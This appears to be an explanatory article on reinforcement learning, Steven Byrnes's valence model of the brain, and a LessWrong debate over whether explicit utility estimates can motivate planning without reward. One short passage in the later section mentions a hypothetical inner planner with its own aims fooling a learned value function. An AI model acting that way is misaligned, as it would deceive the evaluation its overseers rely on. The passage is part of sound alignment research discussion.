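# Whether explicit utility estimates can motivate planning without grounding in primary rewards

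## Reward, value and world models: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as an animal or a program, learns to act well from rewards and punishments. Many neuroscientists and some AI researchers describe the human brain as a reinforcement learner that also plans. It predicts what would follow from an action and favours the actions whose results it rates highly. Such a planner needs beliefs about what will happen and something that makes it prefer some outcomes to others. Theorists usually assign these jobs to separate parts of the system. The question is whether a belief could do both. If it could, an abstract judgement such as "this plan has the highest expected utility" (the highest average value, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability) could move an agent to act without help from reward. Writers in neuroscience, moral philosophy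 and AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have given answers.

An explicit utility estimate is a belief, open to reasoning, about how good a plan's results would be. Suppose someone compares her options for the evening and concludes that going to the gym would be best, but stays on the sofa. Her beliefs about the gym may all be true and her comparison sound. Her conclusion may not motivate her at all, because explicit utility estimates have no motivating force until reward gives them some, and nothing in her history of rewards has done so. Or it may motivate her without help from reward, but less strongly than something else does tonight.

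The dispute took roughly this form in comments on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Towards_Keeperhood, a pseudonymous commenter, suggested that explicit estimates actually determine the choices of very capable reasoners. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, answered that the idea of high utility attracts nobody unless rewards such as food or comfort have made it attractive.

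### How reward becomes value

A primary reward is a signal that an agent treats as good or bad without having learned to. Pain is one, and so is the taste of food to a hungry person. A banknote is not, because people have to learn that it is valuable.

The world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts what is true and what an action will lead to. It can improve without any reward. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of someone who expects a ball to bounce, hears it land with a thud, and expects a thud next time. If he drops the ball on his foot to see what will happen, and it hurts, he also learns that dropping it there is a bad idea. That lesson belongs to the value function, the learned part that estimates how good a state, a thought or a plan is. Engineers also call the value function the critic, and they use its estimates to train or steer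 an actor, the part that selects what to do.

What the value function estimates has an exact definition. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards an agent receives from now on. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps ahead is multiplied by 0.81. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the agent's average return when it starts from s.

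An agent that waited for the whole return before learning anything would wait a long time. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the fact that the return from one state equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after it. If the estimates are right, V(s) should therefore equal, on average, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state that follows. When it does not, the rule moves V(s) part of the way:

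V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent just found and what it had estimated. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

Suppose a light comes on (the cue), the agent then reaches a place with food (the food state), the food gives a reward of 1, and the trial ends. The cue and the food state both start with a value of 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1.

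| After trial | Value of the cue | Value of the food state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the agent moves from the cue to the food state and receives no reward for the step. The food state's value is still 0, so the cue's value doesn't change. The food then gives a reward of 1, and the food state's value moves halfway from 0 to 1. On the second trial, the step from the cue again gives no reward but leads to a state worth 0.5, so the cue's value rises to 0.25. With more trials, both values approach 1. The agent comes to treat the cue as nearly as good as food because the cue predicts food, even though the cue itself provides none.

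The same arithmetic shows that the rule can spread value between states but can't create it. If every value starts at 0 and no reward ever arrives, the bracket is 0 at every step and no value changes, however long the agent wanders. However, a designer, or evolution, may start some values above zero. A realistic value function also estimates values from features instead of storing a separate number for each state, so a new place that resembles the food state can get a high value before the agent has visited it.

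### Planning still needs an evaluation

At the cue, the agent can now turn left, towards the food state, or right, into an empty corridor. Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011), in *The value of foresight*, describe two ways of making such a choice, habitual and goal-directed control. The habitual controller retrieves a cached value for each action, a stored number that records how much reward the action has brought in similar circumstances. In reinforcement learning this is called model-free control, because it does not use a model of where the action leads. The goal-directed, or model-based, controller instead stores which outcome follows from which action and what each outcome is worth, and works out the value of turning left from these when it needs it.

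Model-free and model-based agents behave differently when the world changes. Suppose the agent sees someone move the food from the left-hand place to the right-hand corridor. A model-free agent still has a high value stored for "left", so it will go left, find nothing, and gradually lower that value. A model-based agent can change its choice before it moves. Pezzulo and Rigoli, following earlier work by Daw and colleagues, say that the two controllers coexist and compete in the brain. Habit tends to control behavior in simple settings after long practice, they say, and planning tends to control it in novel or changing ones.

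It would be easy to conclude that a good enough model makes the value function unnecessary. It doesn't. An agent that looks n steps ahead scores a plan by adding up the rewards it predicts on the way and then the value of the state where the look-ahead stops:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With a look-ahead of one step, the agent at the cue correctly predicts that going left leads to food and going right leads to an empty corridor. These predictions alone give it no basis for choosing a direction. It prefers left only once it assigns a value of 0.875 to the food state and 0 to the corridor. If it searched to the end of the trial, it would not need these value estimates, but it would still need an evaluation of the outcome, in the form of a predicted reward for eating.

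Neither term in a plan's score is reward itself. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a kind of agent whose planner cannot query the reward function about hypothetical outcomes. It can only observe the rewards it receives and learn to predict them. Such an agent learns both a model of the reward at each step and a value function for the long run, as does MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Every evaluation in an imagined plan is therefore an estimate. Mathematically, the last term of the score could be a number the agent reached by argument ("this outcome would be worth 90") just as well as one produced by temporal-difference learning. People disagree about whether an agent built like a brain could use the argued number this way, and what would have to happen first.

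Psychologists explain the value of outcomes to animals by the state of the body. Pezzulo and Rigoli adopt Niv and colleagues' definition of motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. Hunger is a mapping that gives food a high utility, and thirst is one that gives drink a high utility. In the standard models, the agent uses whichever mapping is active when it chooses. This goes wrong when motivation changes before the outcome arrives, as when a diner orders pie while hungry but is full by the time it comes.

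Pezzulo and Rigoli's solution is to let the agent predict its own drives. In their model, hunger and the amount of food present each range from 0 to 4. Hunger at the next step equals present hunger minus the food found, with a minimum of 0. An agent at hunger 4 that expects a meal of size 3 before a pie arrives can predict that its hunger will be 1 by then, and value the pie less. Similarly, people go to the supermarket on a full stomach because they expect to be hungry later. A belief about the future can therefore change a plan's present value without changing present hunger, which goes some way towards an explicit utility estimate. But the rule that makes food worth more to a hungry agent is built into the model. The agent reasons about when that rule will apply, but never about whether food should matter.

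### Wanting, liking and judging good

The woman on the sofa may stand in three different relations to the gym, and ordinary talk of "valuing" something runs them together.

Wanting is the pull towards doing something. Byrnes calls the brain signal that determines whether a thought is kept and acted on or dropped "valence", and he places it much nearer to wanting than to pleasure. In his example, a person who is cold goes upstairs to get a sweater. Climbing the stairs isn't pleasant, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" motivates him because it includes the expected warmth. Negative valence is likewise distinct from displeasure. Someone doing algebra thinks of subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and drops the idea without finding it unpleasant.

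Liking is felt pleasantness, as in the middle of a back massage. It is a form of affect, the family of states that feel good or bad, including pleasure, pain, emotion and mood. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of desires, emotions and moods, and reports a growing view that it is the common currency of all intuitive decision-making. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, rather than being a kind of command ("more of this!"). If he is right, a pleasant feeling carries an estimate of value, though not one that the person reached by reasoning. Below, "valence" has Byrnes's sense unless the text says otherwise.

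Judging something good means believing that it is good, or better than the alternatives. The belief is part of the world model, like other beliefs, and can change with evidence and argument. It can even be a belief about one's own feelings. Byrnes points out that a person who says "in that situation I would be so incredibly angry" may be imagining fury while only mildly annoyed, with a slightly raised pulse and slightly tense hands. Similarly, she can predict that she would be keen on the gym if she went regularly, while feeling no keenness at all.

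In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes what she calls a straightforward answer to where values are found in thought, which is that people, or their brains, decide using explicit value representations, and those representations are their values. A cached number for "turn left" would be explicit in that sense, since the system stores and uses it, but it would not be an explicit utility estimate in the sense meant here, because argument cannot change it.

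Byrnes says that, given his definition of valence, it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone drags herself to the gym with no enthusiasm, some part of the thought, perhaps getting it over with or proving that she can, must have been motivating enough. No example of a person acting without valence could refute this, because the action itself is taken to show that valence was present. The claim that an explicit estimate needs valence to produce action is therefore close to true by definition, and settles little. The substantive question is where valence comes from, and whether a judgement can be enough to produce it.

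The sofa example doesn't settle the question either. Byrnes holds that valence attaches to thoughts rather than activities, so "I will keep my New Year's resolution" may attract a person while "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" repels her, though both describe the same trip. Her judgement can stay the same all evening while her desire to go changes with the thought she is having. This could happen if judgements had no motivating force, but also if they had some and it was often outweighed.

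### Three senses of grounding

The phrase "without grounding in primary rewards" is ambiguous, so people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions. The example of the light and the food is enough to distinguish these questions.

A value has grounding in origin if past primary rewards produced it. The cue's value of 0.5 after three trials has this grounding, because without food it would still be 0. For explicit estimates, the question is whether "this plan has the highest expected utility" could motivate an agent if no reward had ever been attached to that idea or to anything the agent connects with it. Human cases are poor evidence on this. Every adult who acts on a careful calculation has had years of praise, relief and good food, some of which followed from careful calculation. A defender of reward can therefore nearly always find a past reward that might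 explain the action, which is a reason to distrust both the apparent counterexample and the explanation by past reward.

A value, once acquired, is grounded in upkeep if it fades unless primary rewards keep confirming it. Suppose both values in the example have reached 1 and the food is then removed for good. On the first trial without food, the food state falls to 0.5, but the cue stays at 1 because the food state was still valued at 1 when the agent stepped to it from the cue. The cue then falls to 0.75 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third. It falls only because the update keeps running. If α is set to 0 after training, the cue keeps its value of 1 forever. That value still originated in reward but no longer depends on reward for upkeep, so a motive's survival after its rewards end is not evidence about how it began.

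A value has present grounding if a primary reward signal is active while the value motivates the agent. The person on the massage table who decides to stay there is motivated by a value of this kind. When the agent sees the light and sets off for the food, its value lacks present grounding, because it hasn't eaten yet and is motivated only by a learned estimate. Textbook reinforcement learning therefore routinely allows motivation without present reward, so a person who works toward a distant goal is not a counterexample to the view that all motivation derives from reward.

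The line is harder to draw in a living brain, because the body can respond to plans as well as meals. Byrnes describes someone low on salt who thinks of eating a salty cracker. He has learned that the cracker would supply salt, while his brainstem detects the shortage directly from his body. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem combines the two and issues a positive reward for the thought itself, before he eats anything. If so, the absence of food doesn't prove that present reward is absent. An experimenter would also have to rule out a reward for the idea.

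## The view that all motivation is grounded in primary reward

Steven Byrnes holds that every human motive comes ultimately from innate drives, his other name for primary rewards. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* he describes the drives as circuits that the genome builds. They include circuits for pain, hunger, compassion, guilt, the wish for revenge and the wish to be liked, and he expects there are hundreds more.

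Byrnes's view is based on a model of how the whole brain makes decisions, which he has revised several times, most recently in June 2026. He presents the model as his own hypothesis ("things that I believe right now") and warns that it simplifies the mechanism and the anatomy.

### From a thought to an action

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns all of its content during a person's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains the innate drives, and genes fix most of its wiring.

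A decision begins in the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, which serves as both the world model and the actor. It produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or a command to stand up. What the person perceives and knows limits which thoughts it can produce. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar, but he can't think that he is doing it now. Within these limits, reinforcement learning influences which thought it produces.

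The Thought Assessors then score the thought. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of these small predictors, and each learns to predict a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another crying. If someone thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", the sweetness assessor can predict a sweet taste from the thought alone. Another assessor, in the striatum, estimates the thought's valence and is the value function in Byrnes's model.

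People learn concepts such as "candy shop" and "job interview", so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, and no inborn circuit can respond to them directly. The assessors solve this problem by turning every thought into the same fixed list of scores, which inborn circuits can respond to.

Next, the Steering Subsystem combines the scores with its own information about pain, hunger, taste and so on, and sets the thought's actual valence. In what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, it adopts the striatum's guess. In override mode, it sets a different value. If a man eagerly lifts a spoonful of soup and burns his tongue, the guess was positive but the pain makes the actual valence negative. A score other than the valence guess can also cause an override, as in Byrnes's account of salt-deprived animals that are about to taste salt. He doubts that the modes are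 strictly separate and suggests that the Steering Subsystem may take something like a weighted average:

actual valence = (1 − k) × guess + k × innate response

With k = 0 it defers completely, and with k = 1 it ignores the guess.

If the actual valence is clearly positive, the thought stays, grows stronger and can move muscles or call up further thoughts. If it is negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another. Byrnes illustrates this with a fish that is swimming left towards its cave when it passes an opening to the reef where it feeds. For a fraction of a second, the thought of swimming right replaces that of swimming left. If the new thought has a lower valence, it vanishes and the fish carries on to the cave. Byrnes thinks people compare plans one after another in the same way. "I will go to the gym" and "I will go to the café" are different patterns of activity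 in the same neurons, so a person can't think both at once.

The actual valence also trains the assessor that guessed it, by a rule similar to temporal-difference learning. Most of the time there is little to correct, because the Steering Subsystem is deferring to the guess. Byrnes agrees that, in this mode, all the information that separates good thoughts from bad ones comes from the learned parts of the brain. Someone can therefore plan for an hour motivated only by guesses, without any present grounding. Byrnes holds that the guesses are still grounded in their origin, because they reflect earlier actual valences, which trace back to occasions when an innate drive set the value itself. He thinks they are also grounded in their upkeep, because rewards go on correcting the value function throughout life.

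### Why beliefs supply only the "is"

In Byrnes's account, the world model deals with what is true, and value and reward deal with what ought to be. He bases this distinction on how the two parts learn. The cortex predicts sensory input, which arrives a moment later and shows whether the prediction was right. Preferences get no such correction, since an animal never observes the correct way to divide its time between looking for food and looking for a mate. Evolution favoured animals that divided their time well, and their descendants inherit circuits that make the trade-off.

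Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only state what is. A cortex without a Steering Subsystem would have nothing but predictions, so by this principle it could never arrive at an "ought". He adds that if programmers set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero at every step, it would make random moves forever and would never develop a concern for justice.

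Neither argument quite establishes that all motivation is grounded in primary reward. Hume's law is about which inferences are valid, but the question here is what can cause a desire. A brain could have a mechanism by which believing a thing is good makes a person want it, even if no valid inference leads from the belief to the desire. MuZero's designers gave it no source of preference except reward, so its behavior without reward cannot show whether brains have another source.

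Byrnes's remaining argument is a regress. He asks why a woman on hunger strike for freedom cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If she answers that freedom leads to something else, he can ask why she cares about that. Eventually something must simply feel good or bad, and he thinks only an innate drive can make it feel that way.

Byrnes thinks innate drives are behind both a hunger striker's wish to eat and her conflicting wish for freedom, though many people would describe her as using reason to overcome appetite. He thinks the contest seems so unequal because her foresight and planning help pride but mostly not hunger. To bind herself in advance, for instance by announcing the strike, she has to think about herself. Such thoughts easily call up thoughts of how she looks to other people, which engage social drives such as pride.

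This account shows how a drive could lie behind a principled act. But the regress shows only that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere. It might end in a drive, in a goal she now has for its own sake, or in her judgement that freedom is good. Byrnes needs a further reason to rule out the last two.

### The candy plan

How does the value function turn a complicated thought into one number? As a simple model, Byrnes proposes that it adds up contributions from the concepts in the thought. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed would combine the values of that particular bear, of teddy bears in general, of fuzzy things and of things on the bed. In symbols,

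valence guess ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where a is how strongly the thought activates a concept, and w is the weight that the value function has learned for that concept.

In the comments on his Shortform, Byrnes applies this to a plan to pick the lock of a cabinet and eat the candy inside. Suppose that "eating candy" has a weight of +5 because it has reliably led to reward, and that "standing up while tired" has a weight of −2. (The numbers are invented.) Standing up is certain, so its activation is 1. If the person expects to have the candy within a minute, the activation of "eating candy" might be 0.9, and the plan scores

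5 × 0.9 − 2 × 1 = +2.5

He gets up. If he expects the lock to take six hours, the activation might be only 0.3:

5 × 0.3 − 2 × 1 = −0.5

He stays where he is. The plan becomes attractive once the activation of "eating candy" passes 0.4.

The world model predicted whether the plan would work and how soon, and its prediction determined the 0.9 or the 0.3. The value function supplied only the +5 and the −2, so it needed no information about locks. If the man finds the key in a drawer, the activation rises and so does his motivation, although candy is worth just as much to him as before. Byrnes's view can accommodate sensible planning because it allows beliefs to have a large effect on what people do, by activating concepts that already have a value.

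However, activation can't just measure how likely and how near the candy is. A vivid daydream about cake probably activates "eating cake" more strongly than the thought of finding a cash machine to pay for the ingredients, although the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote part of his account in January 2026 after a reader raised this objection. He now says that some signals in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell the two apart, and that the assessors learn early in life to give workable plans more valence. He doesn't say what these signals are. The 0.9 and the 0.3 should therefore stand for how real the prospect is to the person, however the brain represents that.

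The sum has trouble explaining why someone who hates going to the dentist likes the thought "my dentist's appointment is nearly over". The thought activates the concept of the appointment, which has a negative weight, but it is pleasant precisely because the appointment is ending. Byrnes replies that concepts are subtler than words, so "the appointment as something about to end" can be a concept with its own positive weight. That may well be true, but without an independent way to find out which concepts a person has, he could explain any exception by adding another concept. The formula is useful for illustrating the view, but it isn't yet a theory that anyone could test against a brain.

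### Believing that a cake will be good

Byrnes's account of how a weight gets its value begins with a man about to eat prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, for the first time. If asked, he would sincerely say that the cake will be delicious, but he does not viscerally expect it to be. Byrnes means that the man's world model contains the belief, while his Thought Assessors predict only a mild reaction. The Thought Assessors learn from the Steering Subsystem's signals, and the man can't adjust them by deciding to or by being sure that he is right.

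Then he takes a bite. Taste signals reach the brainstem, which responds with strong positive valence, salivation and a change in heart rate. This response is much stronger than the assessors predicted, and the error updates them. From then on, they predict a higher valence for any thought that activates "myself eating prinsesstårta", so an inborn response to certain tastes has produced a learned response to a concept.

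The man can now plan to get this cake, even though he has never done so before. Byrnes describes a ladder of thoughts, from idly thinking about the cake, to working out how he might get some, to deciding to get it, to bringing the fork to his mouth. Long before he tried prinsesstårta, his assessors had learned from other foods and goals that thoughts lower on the ladder often lead to higher ones, and that the highest often come just before getting the thing itself. Once the cake has value, every thought on the ladder gains some value too, and the higher ones gain more. Valence therefore rises as he moves towards the cake and falls as he moves away, so he tends to go from daydreaming about it to ordering it.

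Suppose he wants to order a cake for next week but feels sick today. He knows he'll be well by then and will enjoy it. But the thought of ordering activates the prediction "this will lead to eating", and the Steering Subsystem, which is receiving signals of nausea, lowers the thought's valence, so ordering feels faintly disgusting. He may place the order anyway, perhaps because the learned value of the cake outweighs the nausea, or because he thinks of himself as a person who plans ahead and that thought has its own valence. According to Byrnes, his knowledge about next week doesn't motivate him by itself in either case.

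The distinction between believing and viscerally expecting is familiar, and it fits the experience of ordering food while ill. The first bite is weaker evidence because the man already had a mild positive expectation, presumably from other cakes. His belief that this one would be delicious may have contributed a little or nothing to his taking the bite. Finding out would require a case in which someone had the belief without the mild expectation.

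### Shirts with an odd number of buttons

Explicit utility estimates can still influence action on this view. Byrnes accepts that a person's world model can contain the concept "I will have high expected utility", and that this concept can acquire high valence. The person will then tend to do what she believes will bring her high utility, at least while she is thinking about it and other things being equal.

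In the formula, the estimate is one more concept with a weight and an activation. Suppose the man who faces six hours with the lock, whose plan scored −0.5, calculates that the plan has the highest expected utility of all his options. He is certain of this, so the activation of that concept is 1. If its weight is +3, the score rises to +2.5 and he starts on the lock. If its weight is 0, the score remains −0.5 however certain he is. Whether the estimate can motivate him without grounding in primary reward therefore depends on where its weight comes from.

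Byrnes argues that all motivation must come from primary reward, and his main argument is a thought experiment. He defines "my utility" as the proportion of shirts on Earth that have an odd number of buttons. You could form correct beliefs about which plans would raise your utility, and even rank the plans, but you would have no wish to carry out any of them, and raising your utility would seem pointless. He concludes that "utility" motivates people only when what it refers to is connected to their rewards.

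In a similar example from *Valence & Normativity*, one person tells another that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. Asked why, he answers that an odd number would be bad. The conversation can go no further. If he had said that following some principle would bring justice to the oppressed, his listener would have been interested, because she already finds that idea attractive.

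The conversation also shows that, in Byrnes's model, argument can change what someone wants. If one thought regularly leads to another, the first acquires some of the second's valence, even if this happens only in the person's head. An argument that links a dull policy to justice can therefore make someone want the policy, but only if they already find justice attractive.

The shirt example shows that calling a quantity "utility" doesn't make it motivating, but it is less clear that the example shows anything about judgements of value. A person who accepts the definition about shirts has only agreed to use a word in a certain way. She doesn't believe that a world with more odd-buttoned shirts is better. Someone who thinks that judgements of value can motivate by themselves would therefore also expect her to feel no motivation, since she has made no such judgement.

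A better test would need a person who sincerely concludes that more odd-buttoned shirts would be good, even though nothing connects such shirts to anything she has ever found rewarding. Byrnes would probably doubt that such a person could exist. He describes careful evaluation as a series of thoughts, each with its own immediate valence, and he considers the difference between "this is the moral thing to do" and "I want to do this" fuzzy. On this view, a conclusion with no valence behind it would hardly count as a sincere conclusion about what is good. His opponents consider such a conclusion an ordinary belief, so the shirt example alone is unlikely to persuade them.

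### Rewards for thoughts

People make sacrifices for causes that will never feed them or keep them warm. Byrnes's view would have trouble explaining this if primary rewards were only things like food and warmth, but he thinks that some drives are social and that a thought can be enough to activate them, as with the salty cracker. In textbook reinforcement learning, by contrast, reward depends only on the agent's situation and its action.

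His 2025 posts on social drives focus on two of these rewards. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure good for a person and their suffering bad for her. Approval Reward makes it good for her when someone has warm feelings while thinking about her. How much she wants a person's approval depends on how strongly she reacts to the thought of that person, so she most wants the approval of people she admires.

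A 2026 post by Byrnes applies this to Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends admire people who know about wine. When he talks about it, they are visibly pleased with him, which gives him a primary reward. Later, alone with a bottle, he imagines how pleased they would be. The innate response generalises from the approval he sees to the approval he imagines, so this thought is rewarding too. After enough such moments, knowing about wine feels good in itself, even if Bob is not thinking of his friends. Byrnes also describes a route that starts from Bob's own enjoyment. Because Bob loves wine, he comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being someone they would approve of. Byrnes is still unsure about the details of this route.

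An explicit utility estimate could come to motivate someone in the same way. Suppose a student admires a teacher who makes decisions by calculating expected utility. When she calculates it herself, she imagines the teacher's approval, which is rewarding. In time, the thought "this plan has the highest expected utility" becomes attractive, whatever the plan is. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for most human work towards distant goals.

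Byrnes's theory offers an explanation of how a circuit in the hypothalamus could respond to something as abstract as an imagined teacher. An essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration, but it can produce a set of innate reactions, and over the years the Thought Assessors have learned which patterns in the cortex predict them. When a pattern such as "important scientist thinks badly of me" becomes active, the assessors signal the predicted reactions to the innate circuits, which respond. Laughter may develop in a similar way. A baby laughs when it detects a slight danger in a safe situation, as in tickling, and an adult laughs at a joke because the assessors have learned to recognise far more abstract mixtures of threat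 and safety.

Towards_Keeperhood, the commenter who argued against Byrnes on LessWrong, found it odd that a brain would reward people for imagining approval. Evolution could have built a simpler system that rewards them only when they actually impress someone. The value function would then learn to predict the reward, and that prediction would make thoughts of impressing people attractive. Bob would behave much the same under either design.

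The designs differ in what should happen when the real approval never arrives. Under the simpler one, the value function predicts a reward that doesn't come, so the motive should fade. If imagining approval is itself a reward, as in Byrnes's design, the motive can last indefinitely. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would appear to a cartoon character, who can't approve of anyone. Towards_Keeperhood thought it plausible that people take values from fiction and agreed that Byrnes's design predicts this better, but he suspected that readers ask themselves what the character would do rather than imagine impressing the character. The example is also compatible with the simpler design, because real people sometimes approve of a reader for behaving like the character, and that could sustain the motive. In 2026 Byrnes was undecided about whether virtues that depend on approval need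 occasional contact with real people to survive.

### What the view forbids

Once imagined approval counts as a primary reward, it is hard to think of a motive that Byrnes's view couldn't explain. If a woman gives her savings away anonymously, she may have imagined that someone she admires would be proud of her. If she says no such thought occurred to her, an earlier reward may have shaped her value function. Byrnes agrees that this kind of reward can support very different motives, because the norms people approve of are partly arbitrary. His list of drives is also open-ended. He says he sometimes feels like doing a silly dance in front of a mirror, and he is sure that some innate circuits are responsible, although neither he nor anyone else knows which ones.

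On this view, every motive came from some innate drive. Failed searches for the drive cannot refute a claim of this form, since the drive may be undiscovered. Extreme behavior cannot refute it either, because the view allows for hunger strikes, and Byrnes even gives the example of someone who decides to have surgery on his own Steering Subsystem because that subsystem assigned the idea a positive valence.

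The claim would be even less informative if anything innate could count as a drive. Suppose humans are born with a circuit that gives positive valence to whatever they sincerely judge to be best. This circuit would fit Byrnes's definition of an innate drive as a device, built by the genome, that produces certain signals in certain situations. "All motivation comes from innate drives" would then be true, but explicit judgements of value would also motivate people without any history of reward, which is what his opponents believe. To disagree with them, Byrnes has to deny that such a circuit exists, and the shirt example suggests that he does.

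With that denial included, the view is falsifiable. It implies that a sincere judgement of value can't motivate someone if neither experience nor reasoning has connected the judgement to anything she already finds good or bad, and it doesn't resemble any such thing. It also implies that argument alone can't always produce agreement about what to do. Two people could share every belief about a plan and still differ in how much they want to carry it out, because their drives differ in strength. Byrnes thinks these differences are large and hopes to explain much of human personality with them. The view also predicts that people with a weak approval drive will be less moved by conclusions whose appeal depends on pride, even when they fully accept them. Researchers could test this if they could measure the drive's strength separately, say from bodily reactions to praise.

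The view also implies that if the student's attachment to expected utility comes from imagining her teacher's approval, it should weaken once he is disgraced and she loses respect for him, unless another reward has taken over. If it stayed just as strong, Byrnes could suggest that the reward comes from another admired person or from her own self-image. Each suggestion would need its own evidence, and an investigator could ask Byrnes to name the reward before the student learns of the disgrace.

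Independent evidence for the proposed circuits would also make the explanations less arbitrary, and the Asterisk essay cites some. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect many specialised drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and make mice seek company. These results support the idea that some social motives are innate, but they don't show that all other motives derive from innate ones, and the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

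Songbirds provide the closest parallel to a reward that depends on a memory or thought. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, which shows that a brain can generate its own teaching signals by comparing a sound with something it has learned. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. But the bird hears real notes as it sings, whereas Byrnes's explanation of human ideals requires that merely imagining a proud teacher be enough to produce a reward.

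## The view that planning can run on explicit utility estimates

Simon Skade, who did alignment research from 2022 to 2025, argued against Byrnes on LessWrong under the name Towards_Keeperhood. He doubted that the value function explains much about what the most capable reasoners achieve, because he thought it too simple to tell a good abstract plan from a bad one. He suggested that the world model could calculate how much each plan would accomplish, and that the value function could learn to repeat the result. Someone whose brain worked this way would pursue goals that she holds as beliefs.

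Byrnes had called an agent "inner aligned" if its learned value function's estimates of plans agree with the rewards those plans eventually bring. Skade answered that such an agent could still go wrong, because its planning happens in the Thought Generator. He first imagined that a second planner with its own aims might develop there and fool the value function. Byrnes thought this unlikely, since a process that searches for good models of the world would be a very inefficient way to produce a complete planner. Skade then asked about a more ordinary case, a person who relies on her own calculations.

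Skade and Byrnes agree that the value function is simple. Skade pictured it as a crude map from a plan's predicted effects to a number, and Byrnes replied that this was closer to his own view than the cleverer function Skade had attributed to him. They sometimes talked past each other because Skade mainly wanted to know where the ability to carry out very hard plans comes from, while Byrnes wanted to know what makes a plan attractive.

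### Subgoals far from the goal

Skade used his own work as an example. He thought he did it mainly for the sake of a future in which happy people fill the galaxies, but he rarely pictured that future while working. He was more likely to be thinking about how to clarify a goal so that he could evaluate a training method and find out whether it could make an AI safe. According to Byrnes, a plan attracts someone when the thought of it activates a concept that already has value, as with the candy in the locked cabinet. Skade's chain of subgoals is too long to fit into one thought, so thinking about his current task can't activate the idea of that future and make the task attractive in this way.

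Learning from reward does not obviously help. In the example of the light and the food, the cue gained no value until the second trial, because value moved back only one step per trial. With twenty steps, the first step would gain no value until the twentieth success. Faster versions of the rule exist, but they still need at least one success unless there are built-in values or a resemblance to something familiar, and a person trying something new has had none.

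Skade proposed that the world model stores an expected utility for each subgoal. The model starts from the value function's estimate for the final goal and works backwards, estimating how much each subgoal would improve the chance of reaching the next. Suppose a researcher's value function assigns a value of 100 to curing a disease. Finding the right protein to target would raise the chance of a cure from 10% to 30%, so it is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Cleaning her data properly would raise the chance that her experiment finds the protein from 20% to 25%, so it is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1. She can remember that cleaning the data is worth 1 and compare it with other ways of spending the afternoon, without thinking of the cure.

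In this scheme, the 100 still comes from the value function. Skade's addition is that the world model calculates everything below it, and the value function then has to give the thought "clean the data" a valence roughly proportional to the stored number.

Byrnes replied that concepts can be hierarchical. Someone assembling a bookcase can think "I'm following the instructions" without going through every step in her head. In the same way, the researcher can think "I'm working on the cure" all afternoon, so the value of the cure motivates even the dullest task.

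This explains why she keeps going better than it explains how she chooses between tasks. Cleaning data, reading a paper and applying for a grant may all count as working on the cure, although one may be worth ten times as much as another. Byrnes could say that the better task activates "curing the disease" more strongly, as finding the key did with "eating candy". But then the activations would have to differ by about the right amounts, and they would carry the same information as Skade's stored numbers. The main difference left would be that the researcher can state a stored number and argue about it.

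Whether a stored utility estimate is accurate also depends on what the agent does next. Skade once imagined an all-knowing oracle that rates each action by how well it serves a person's ideal preferences. Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, objected that nobody can rate an AI's present action without some expectation about its later ones. For example, whether "The" is a good first word depends on how the AI finishes the sentence. Similarly, cleaning the data is worth 1 only if the researcher goes on to run the experiment. If she is likely to lose interest next month, the correct number is lower. An agent that plans from utility estimates therefore needs accurate beliefs about its own future motivation, but the estimates were supposed to supply that motivation.

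### Approval along the way

Byrnes also denied that people usually do long projects for the sake of distant results. He agreed that they act for consequences on a small scale, as when someone goes upstairs for a sweater. For longer plans, he thought the reward comes while the person is still working. Someone saving for a car would be proud to tell friends and role models "I'm saving money", so saving feels good long before she has the car. As with Bob and his wine, she needn't think about her friends each time she saves.

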